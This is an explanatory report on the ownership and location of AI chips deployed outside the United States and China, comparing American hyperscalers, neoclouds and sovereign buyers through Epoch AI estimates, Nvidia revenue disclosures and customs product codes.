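# Where AI chips are deployed: American cloud companies abroad, sovereign buyers, and the data that could tell them apart

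## What it means for computing power to be in a country

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, while Google has its TPU and Amazon has its Trainium series. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. According to its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, by late 2025 the five biggest designers had together shipped about 20 million of these chips.

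Manufacturers mount several AI chips in a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Operators connect thousands of these servers in a data center, a building designed to supply electricity and remove heat. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole facility needs roughly twice the power its chips use.

AI chips differ so much in performance that simply counting them is misleading. Computing power is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The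 unit measures only peak arithmetic, but memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running models rather than training them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same H100e total can therefore differ considerably in what they can run.

### One server, six countries

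An imaginary server is assembled in Taiwan with Nvidia chips. The buyer's purchasing office is in Singapore, so the invoice goes there. The server goes to Mexico, where a contractor installs it in a rack with others and tests them. It then goes to a data center in Malaysia, where technicians plug it in. A Japanese investment company owns the server and leases it to an American cloud company, which runs it and rents computing time on it to a drug maker in Denmark.

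| What one asks about the server | Country | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the invoice? | Singapore | The seller's accounts |
| Where did the factory ship it? | Mexico | Customs records |
| Where does it run? | Malaysia | Surveys of data centers |
| Where is the owner's headquarters? | Japan | Company filings, purchase reports |
| Where is the operator's headquarters? | United States | The operator's own disclosures |
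| Where is the user's headquarters? | Denmark | Cloud contracts, mostly private |

Singapore is the billing location here, Mexico is the shipping destination, and Malaysia is the host country, the only one of the six where the chips are installed. The owner holds title, the operator runs the data center or the cloud service, and the user is whoever's work runs on the chips. At each border, a customs office records the server under an HS code, the international number for that type of product. An analyst can then compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, a method known as mirror statistics, and look for shipments that only one of them recorded.

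Invoices are the easiest of these records to find, but also the easiest to misread. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue to Singapore. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that customers had centralized their invoicing there, and that over 99% of the data-center computing revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. That figure shows where the customers are based but not where the chips are, since a US-based customer can install them in Ohio or Malaysia.

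Nvidia has since changed its rule and now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. This change alone greatly altered the geographic breakdown of revenue for the quarter to April 2025. According to Nvidia's filing, as quoted by Wccftech, Singapore accounted for 21% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026, or about $19 billion. Subtracting the second quarter's share leaves roughly $9 billion billed to Singapore in the quarter to April 2025. Under the headquarters rule, Nvidia reports a combined $1.07 billion for the same quarter from all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China.

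A buyer's headquarters also doesn't reliably show where the chips are. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, many of which buy for someone else, and the company warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. If a Taiwanese server maker buys chips for a ministry in Berlin, Nvidia books the sale under Taiwan.

The stop in Mexico is realistic too. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a study of American customs data, finds that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of U.S. trade in such products. There is also a delay between the sale of a chip and its use. Chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler, and Epoch AI notes that hardware can take weeks or months to start running even after it arrives.

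### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and sovereign buyers

A hyperscaler is one of the largest operators of computing infrastructure. Here the word means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, though some people leave Oracle out. Meta is the only one of the five without a cloud division, and it uses its chips for its own products.

Sellers use their own customer categories. Nvidia's "Hyperscale" revenue category covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia first reported $37.9 billion in this category, half of its data-center revenue. Three months later it moved one company into the category, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated the quarter's figure as $43.1 billion, or 57%. Because reclassifying one customer can change the figure this much, there is good reason to be wary of any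 claim about "hyperscalers" that doesn't name the companies.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They overlap with the largest cloud companies because Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

Sovereign AI is the loosest of these terms. Here it means computing capacity that a government promotes to serve its own country, whoever owns the machines. On the 2025 call, Kress described it as a nation's ability to develop its own AI with domestic infrastructure, data and talent, and expected more than $20 billion of sovereign revenue that fiscal year. That description is broad enough for a seller to apply it to many customers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a stricter test that requires a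 project to have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment.

Even a project that passes this test may use no government-owned chips. SK Telecom, a private company, leads one of South Korea's sovereign model projects with public funding, but it bought the Nvidia chips itself. Nvidia does not report sales to such buyers separately. Fortune (2026) reported that hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of the company's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter to July 2026. The remaining $40 billion combined sales to sovereign programs, regional neoclouds, ordinary corporations and "air-gapped" sites, which are cut off from outside networks.

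### The question as a table

We can use these terms to set up a grid showing who owns the AI chips deployed abroad. Each row is a host country, each column is a kind of owner, and each cell gives the H100e that owners of that kind have installed in that country as of a given date. A deployment counts as foreign when the host is neither the United States nor mainland China.

| Host country | American hyperscalers | Neoclouds | Sovereign buyers | Other owners |
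|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | a₁ | b₁ | c₁ | d₁ |
| Malaysia | a₂ | b₂ | c₂ | d₂ |
| United Arab Emirates | a₃ | b₃ | c₃ | d₃ |
| (one row for each further host) | … | … | … | … |
| **All foreign hosts** | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** |

American hyperscalers account for most foreign deployments if A is more than half of A + B + C + D, and sovereign buyers do if C is more than half. Quite possibly neither share is that large, because B and D may be large. D includes Chinese cloud companies operating outside China, as well as banks, universities and telephone companies outside any government program. Some owners also fit two columns. A regional neocloud that buys chips for a national program could go under B or C, so whoever fills in the table has to choose one and state the choice. Some companies in B, such as CoreWeave, are also American, so a reader concerned with the US government's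 reach may prefer to add the American part of B to A.

Researchers today mostly have the row and column totals of a larger, worldwide version of this grid, by country and by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world total. These totals don't show how much of the computing power in any foreign country belongs to a given owner.

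The cell a deployment belongs in also depends on whether one counts by ownership, operation or use. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi government department as the owner of the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud and Oracle as its cloud provider and operator, so it belongs in column C by ownership and column A by operation. Counting by use would give a third grid, because the companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the computing power they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures assign what they rent to their cloud suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* therefore presents separate estimates of use for five leading developers. If a Gulf state's national company bought chips and rented them all to an American developer, the chips would have a sovereign owner and an American user.

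Buyers can also account for most of a year's sales abroad without holding most of the stock there. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest twelve months of sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Suppose foreign sales have grown at the same rate, and sovereign buyers took 60% of the last year's sales but only 10% of everything before. They would then hold 40% of the stock abroad.

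Plans are the least reliable guide to where computing power is. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compares two projects. In June 2025, a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in building AI "gigafactories". By December, the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

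Announced investment has the same weakness. CNAS cautions that its investment totals combine early roadmaps with funds already spent. Its entry for the Abu Dhabi cloud lists a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips. Even at $68,000 each, twice the H100's launch price, 4,000 chips would cost under $300 million. The rest of the budget must be for other things or for chips that have yet to arrive, so converting all of it into H100e at market prices would give a figure at least ten times too high.

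### Why the owner matters

Governments care about chips partly because they can restrict access to them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters are hard to hide, that an authority can keep people away from physical hardware, and that computing power is easy to measure. Data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, have none of these properties. But restricting access to a chip requires control of the building or the customer accounts, and after export the owner and operator have that control.

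If American cloud companies own most of the foreign stock, the US government keeps legal power over it because it can still give orders to those companies. The host country therefore gets less independence than the data centers on its soil suggest. However, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that local law may let a host government compel disclosure of data, and that a country hosting enough American infrastructure gains leverage in a dispute. Hosting also exposes the hardware to attack, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. The Brookings paper does not oppose building abroad, and treats the size of these risks as depending in part on whether an American hyperscaler or a foreign company runs the site.

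If national buyers own most of the computing power, the terms of each sale matter more, because the American government has less leverage after the chips ship. Before then, the license or contract has to set conditions on who may use the chips, on resale and on inspection. The government has changed its position on how general such terms should be. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion rule, which Nvidia told investors would have required licenses worldwide for its most popular data-center products. In May the government announced that it would rescind the rule, and the same month President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

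Speaking about China on the 2025 call, Kress argued that every licensed sale benefits the American economy and American leadership, and that America's AI technology can become the world standard if its companies compete everywhere. She speaks for Nvidia, which sells the chips, but the sovereign projects give her argument some support. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. On that view, a national data center moves a country's dependence from American clouds to American chips. But according to the same index, worry about dependence is one of the things driving these projects, and the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% at the index's release in April 2026 to 37% in data current as of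 June.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues hold a broader version of the opposing position. They want capacity concentrated in the United States and allied democracies. They argue that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects, and that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They include allies because they think no democracy, not even the United States, can build all of the infrastructure alone.

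Their own financial model shows how hard that line will be to hold. Delaying a typical 100-megawatt American data center by a year costs more than doubling its electricity price would, and the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, gets projects running in about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. The 22-month estimate leaves out any delay from the war in Iran. An Oracle-run cluster in Abu Dhabi is a success by Kress's standard but at best a compromise by theirs, and how large a compromise depends on whether Oracle or the emirate has final control over the machines.

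## Who buys the chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips and their owners. The best substitute is a pair of datasets from Epoch AI. One estimates how many chips each designer has sold, and the other estimates how those chips are split among buyers. Epoch takes most of its numbers from company accounts and fills the gaps with analysts' reports and its researchers' own judgment.

### From revenue to chips

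Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue every quarter, so the sales estimates rely heavily on its accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with Nvidia's data-center revenue and subtracts networking equipment, which leaves $102.3 billion for the fiscal year to January 2025. It subtracts a further 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. Nvidia tells investors a good deal about which products sold each quarter, so the remaining revenue can be split among chip models. Dividing each model's revenue by its price gives an estimate of how many were sold.

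The hard part is estimating the price, because Nvidia publishes no price list. For the H100 and the similar H200, You and colleagues use $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024, a range they draw from press reports, analysts and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At those prices, $10 billion of sales means between about 310,000 and 400,000 chips. The estimate also depends on how revenue is split among models. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, sold for $10,000 to $15,000, so assigning too much revenue to it would overstate the number of chips and understate their average computing power.

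The result can also be checked against Huang's disclosure that, through October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for an estimate built from revenue and second-hand prices. A Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's numbers would add about 0.85 million H100e, or around 4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

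Google's chips require a longer chain of estimates. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, about 65% of it from custom accelerators, and You and colleagues estimate that about $12 billion came from Google. They then estimate what each TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin. If that margin is 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. They estimate a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

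A revision in January 2026 showed how sensitive this method is to assumptions about production schedules. The researchers had learned that Google switches production to a new TPU faster than they had assumed, so they replaced some older chips in the model with newer ones. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%. Google is the world's largest owner of AI computing power mainly because of its TPUs, so the revision also raised its estimated total substantially.

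The researchers base their Amazon estimate mostly on data centers. Two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Several clues suggest that this is around half of the Trainium2 chips in use, which implies a total of 2 to 3 million. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling chips on the open market, disclosed more than $5 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024. The researchers divide this revenue by chip price, as they do for Nvidia. For the Chinese company Huawei, they combine other analysts' unit counts.

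### From chips to buyers

Custom chips are easy to attribute to buyers. Through the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outsiders. It attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese buyers. The TPU rule will need to change for 2026, because Anthropic has placed $21 billion of TPU orders with Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive described the plan for the year as a gigawatt of those chips, which would be about 600,000 TPUs, or 10% to 20% of expected production.

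Nvidia told investors in most quarters of 2025 that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue, but it did not name them. Epoch AI takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, excluding Meta because it has no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia instead said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over half, and its chief financial officer explained that this meant the top five. The later figure includes Meta, which by then was buying about 13% of Nvidia's data-center products. So although the two figures are similar, the five companies' combined share had fallen, from nearly 60% to about 53% by Epoch AI's estimate.

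Even Nvidia has to estimate these shares, because many of its chips reach hyperscalers through server makers. It infers the final buyer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales records.

Analysts estimate each company's share of the total. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. That revenue includes gaming products, so Epoch AI divides the shares by 0.88, the fraction of Nvidia's 2024 revenue that came from data center products. Meta's share, rounded to 9.5%, becomes about 11%. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000, a ratio similar to Bloomberg's.

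Epoch AI uses capital spending to check its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data-center sales. If Meta had still bought only 11% in 2025, the portion of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, which by itself would suggest a share of 6%. But Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to equipment, so Epoch AI estimates its share at 7% to 8%. Epoch AI keeps Microsoft at 21% and puts Amazon and Google at about 9% each.

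These sources are less independent than they look. Epoch AI adjusted the five companies' shares until their sum fit Nvidia's own statements, so the total comes from Nvidia, while capital spending and analysts' reports mainly affect each company's share of it. The total matters far more than those shares for comparing hyperscalers with everyone else.

Epoch AI treats CoreWeave and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, separately from other buyers. CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Each added chip needed about 1,472 watts, including its share of the other equipment. In 2025 the company reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divides the added 490 megawatts by the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time and estimates that CoreWeave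 added about 247,000 chips. At typical rental prices, all its chips together would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For xAI, Epoch AI adds up the capacity of two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee.

### The discount for buying in bulk

Hyperscalers pay less per chip than smaller customers, so half of Nvidia's revenue corresponds to more than half of its chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that they pay about 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. To correct for this, let *d* be the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. If everyone else pays a full price *P*, then

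- hyperscalers pay *P* × (1 − *d*) per chip, and
- the average price across all buyers is *P* × (1 − *h* × *d*).

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average buyer:

(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* = 0.5 and a 5% discount, this is 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.026. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by roughly 3% to 6%, so a group that accounts for 50% of revenue is assigned 51% to 53% of the chips.

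In this formula, *h* is a share of chips, but Nvidia discloses shares of revenue. Redoing the second calculation with half of revenue instead of half of chips gives 1.053, so using the revenue share for *h* makes little difference. Uncertainty about the size of the discount matters more, but it also changes the result by only a few percentage points.

### How the uncertainty enters

Most of the inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI runs a simulation. Each run picks a random value for every uncertain quantity, such as the price of an H100 in 2024 or Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, and calculates each owner's holdings from those values. Epoch repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave), then publishes the median result as its estimate and the range containing the middle 90% of results as its confidence interval.

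Some of these intervals are much wider than others. CoreWeave's is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, because its filings provide so much detail. The interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Some errors also affect several companies in the same direction. If Nvidia sold more chips than the model assumes, all of its customers probably own more than the estimates show. Two companies can therefore have overlapping intervals even when there is little doubt about which owns more Nvidia chips.

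The simulation can't correct assumptions that every run shares, such as Epoch AI's reading of "large cloud service providers." If Nvidia meant a different set of companies in 2025, all the runs would be wrong in the same direction, and the intervals wouldn't reflect the error.

### Who owns what

The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gives lower figures, with a rise from 60% to about two-thirds. Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs. The other four each own mostly Nvidia chips.

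| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14 million | 71% |
| Google (part of the above) | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | about 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | about 17% |

If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the total, the total is about 20 million. The numbers in the table that Epoch AI doesn't state directly, including the whole last row, are rough estimates based on that total. The row for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI has a separate and very uncertain estimate.

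Most sovereign buyers must fall under "Everyone else", along with dozens of neoclouds, ordinary corporations and research laboratories. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group but thinks neoclouds are probably the most important part.

The totals include all the chips sold since 2022, including some that companies may have retired and others that were not yet installed. Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal criteria for ownership because it wants to know who controls the computing power. For example, it assigns all of xAI's second Memphis site to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. A leasing company that holds title to a hyperscaler's servers could be missing from the data for the same reason.

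Epoch AI's ownership series stops at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI added a dataset on who uses the chips, which covers five American developers in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. The five together used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world total. This fits Epoch AI's earlier judgment that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories.

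Even within one company, an AI lab may use far fewer chips than the company owns. DeepMind uses an estimated 1.58 million H100e, less than a third of what Google owns, because Google also rents chips to outside customers and uses them in its own products. Google doesn't publish the split, so DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The new dataset doesn't yet help with national programs, because Epoch AI (2026) began with American developers, the industry it knows best. It doesn't include the computing power used by Korean or French laboratories, for example.

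### What has changed in 2026

Nvidia's newer accounts give a rough idea of what has happened since. The company now reports all data-center revenue outside "Hyperscale", including sovereign sales, as "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" (ACIE).

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | ACIE | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (restated) | $43.1 billion | $32.1 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
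| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Fortune reported the July figures. The October figures come from secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In August, Nvidia had expected ACIE to provide most of that quarter's growth, but Hyperscale grew by 23% and ACIE by 18%.

ACIE's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue has risen from a year earlier, but the size of the increase depends on the quarter. Nvidia's reported growth rates imply that ACIE made up about 41% of that revenue in the quarter to July 2025 and 31% in the next quarter. Its share rose by 4 percentage points in the year after the first quarter and by 13 in the year after the second. Large orders arrive unevenly, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

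Most ACIE revenue comes from cloud companies. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that car companies had spent $8 billion on their own on-site systems over the previous twelve months, and that finance, manufacturing and health care together had spent $7 billion. The four industries together spent $15 billion in a year, while ACIE brought in $72 billion in the two quarters to July. Kress expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

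Kress attributed part of ACIE's growth to hyperscalers buying extra capacity from neoclouds. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud, Microsoft decides how to use them, but the neocloud owns them and Nvidia books the sale outside Hyperscale. A count by ownership therefore understates how much computing power the hyperscalers control, and so does Nvidia's revenue split.

Nvidia also supports some of the buyers. On the same call, Kress described an arrangement in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if no one else does. This helps the neocloud borrow money, and in return Nvidia takes a share of revenue above a minimum. Lenders still judge each project, but because of this support, ACIE revenue doesn't reflect only independent demand.

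### What Nvidia counts as sovereign

Epoch AI reports that sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. That revenue was about $200 billion, so the sovereign share was about $30 billion, well above the $20 billion or more that Kress had forecast that August. If the 15% figure is accurate, it is the strongest evidence that national buyers have become a major part of the market.

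It is hard to know what Nvidia's sovereign revenue figure includes. Epoch AI calls sovereign AI a marketing term, and many of the companies that own these projects are neoclouds. The same chip can therefore count as sovereign revenue in Nvidia's presentation and as a neocloud's chip in an ownership table, so adding the two categories would count it twice.

Nvidia says the revenue comes mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The list would be surprising if the buyers were ministries purchasing supercomputers, because it omits the Gulf states, Japan, India and South Korea. Two neoclouds have their headquarters in listed countries, Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in the United Kingdom. They could plausibly account for much of the Dutch and British revenue, but this is a guess.

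If the guess is right, part of the "sovereign" revenue may come from chips installed in the United States. A neocloud based in Amsterdam can install its chips in New Jersey and rent them to an American company. Nvidia's list gives the countries where the customers are based, which may not be where the chips are installed.

The overlap with hyperscalers is probably smaller. Epoch AI can't rule it out, but thinks it is small at most, given the customer countries. That is a reasonable judgment for 2025, but it may become less so if more governments hire American companies to run their national clouds.

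On the August 2026 call, Kress said that Nvidia's sovereign business runs "primarily through the regional neoclouds". Her examples included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. She said this is because a country can offer a local cloud company land and power on terms that it would never give a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia profits from having customers other than the hyperscalers, which design competing chips, so it has an interest in presenting regional clouds as a national cause.

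Sovereign sales are growing quickly, whatever they include. Nvidia said that they rose by 35% in the quarter to July 2026 and had more than tripled in a year. Its total data-center revenue grew by a factor of about 2.2 over the same year, from $41 billion to $89 billion, so the sovereign share of the total grew by a factor of about 1.4 or more. A share of 10% in mid-2025 would have become about 14% a year later, and a share of 15% about 21%. Even 21% is well below Hyperscale's 55%, though these are worldwide shares, and Hyperscale's includes everything the hyperscalers install in the United States.

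### Why revenue by country doesn't locate the chips

Nvidia also publishes its revenue by country, but these figures don't reliably show where its products go. In its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia reported that revenue billed in Singapore made up 18% of its total, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%.

Reading the revenue table as a record of where AI chips are located would wrongly suggest that a city-state of six million people was one of their largest hosts in the world. The table doesn't support the theory that chips were smuggled, either.

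Nvidia's switch to reporting revenue by the direct customer's headquarters removed most of the Singapore distortion but created a new one in Taiwan. Customers with headquarters there accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thinks a large part of this came from the server maker Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from its Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

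About $20 of every $100 that Nvidia earned appears under Taiwan, and as much as $15 of that was for American and European buyers. The 76% figure is useful because it is based on the end customer rather than the assembler. But it combines the United States and Europe, which a count of foreign deployments has to separate. It also reflects where the end customer is based, not where the servers run.

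### Owners without locations

Epoch AI's ownership data can't fill this gap because the location of the chips is outside the project's scope. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers fairly commonly build data centers abroad. If Microsoft moved 100,000 chips from Iowa to Ireland, every number in the ownership dataset would stay the same. A separate Epoch AI dataset gives the locations of many large data centers, but these hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

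An owner's nationality doesn't reliably show where its chips are, even when the owner is well known. Oracle rents computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Epoch AI notes that the data centers Oracle uses for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. Knowing that these chips have an American owner and a Chinese user doesn't identify the country that hosts them. For the smaller owners grouped under "everyone else", the data usually omit both the owner's name and the chips' location.

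## Where the chips are shipped

Customs records generally show where chips were shipped, which ownership data do not, but they don't identify the owner. They suit AI chips better than most products because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining each processor to its memory on a shared base. A chip running anywhere else has therefore almost certainly crossed a border, and some customs office should have a record of it.

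When goods arrive, the importer or its broker files an entry, which typically lists the importer's name, a description of the goods, a product code, the value, quantity and weight, and the countries of origin and shipment. Statistical offices add up these entries and publish monthly totals by product code and partner country, without the importers' names or the descriptions. A published total might show that one country imported $5 billion of goods under a given code from another, and an analyst has to work out how many AI chips that included.

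### Four product codes

The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system, and most countries add more digits of their own. Four six-digit codes cover most AI hardware.

| Code | Category | AI hardware under this code | Other goods under this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX and HGX | Ordinary servers, many desktop computers |
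| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator cards, in some countries' practice | Ordinary graphics cards and other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerators, in Nvidia's own classification | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips not yet mounted on a board | Processors for phones, laptops and cars |

None of these codes is specific to AI, and the first four digits alone are even less specific. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported a jump in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, but acknowledged that the codes alone couldn't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, explains that the Taiwanese trade agency's figures stop at the four-digit heading, 8471, which covers both. At six digits, laptops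 have their own code, 8471.30, but ordinary servers still share 8471.50 with AI servers.

Codes with more than six digits identify products more precisely. *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to sort the ten-digit American codes into those that matter for AI infrastructure and those that don't. It finds that the AI-related group made up 23% of American imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports grew by 3%. That group covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, so it is much broader than chips. Countries also divide their codes differently after the sixth digit, which makes the exercise hard to repeat worldwide.

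Analysts don't always use the same customs code for servers. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, measures servers with code 8471.80 and reports $35 billion of world imports in 2023. But Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50, so this figure probably misses most of them.

The code for processors, 8542.31, is probably the worst of the four for finding AI chips, though it seems the natural choice. OEC counts $304 billion of world imports under it in 2023, about three times what Nvidia earned from data-center products other than networking in the fiscal year to January 2025. Most of that trade must be other processors, or the same processors counted again as they cross several borders.

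Chip import figures also miss many of the chips a country uses. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, so it should be importing around 15% of world production. It reports only $40 billion of chip imports, which the paper puts at 3% of the world total. Domestic production and reported imports together account for only half of what Americans use. Much of the rest presumably arrives inside phones, computers and servers, and is recorded under the codes for those products. A ranking of countries by processor imports would therefore favor places that assemble electronics over places that run data centers.

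### From dollars to computing power

Customs offices record values in money, so an analyst who wants H100e has to convert them. For a shipment, or a month's total, the calculation is

H100e = *V* × *a* / *c*

where *V* is the customs value, *a* is the fraction of that value that consists of AI hardware, and *c* is the cost of one H100e of computing power. The quantity field is little help, because a server with eight chips can count as one item and so can a loose circuit board.

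*c* varies greatly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chips that reached China in breach of export controls, gives the dollar value and H100e of several large lots. Dividing the dollar value by the H100e gives the following costs per H100e.

| Hardware | Value | H100e | Cost per H100e | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | $140 million | 5,600 | $25,000 | 40,000 |
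| Servers, half of the chips B200s | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | $17,700 | 56,000 |
| Servers, 80% of the chips B200s | $1.7 billion | 111,000 | $15,300 | 65,000 |
| H20s imported by China | $18 billion | 220,000 | $82,000 | 12,000 |

Buyers get more computing power per dollar from the B200, a Blackwell chip, than from the older H100. An analyst who assumed that all imports cost $25,000 per H100e would overstate the computing power of the weakened H20s more than threefold and understate that of the lot with the most B200s by about 40%. The right price per H100e also changes every few months as new models replace old ones.

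H100e somewhat undervalues the H20, which has more memory than the H100 and is better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. But other analysts use the unit too. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converts chips the same way as Epoch AI, so the two sets of estimates are comparable.

### Epoch AI's import estimates

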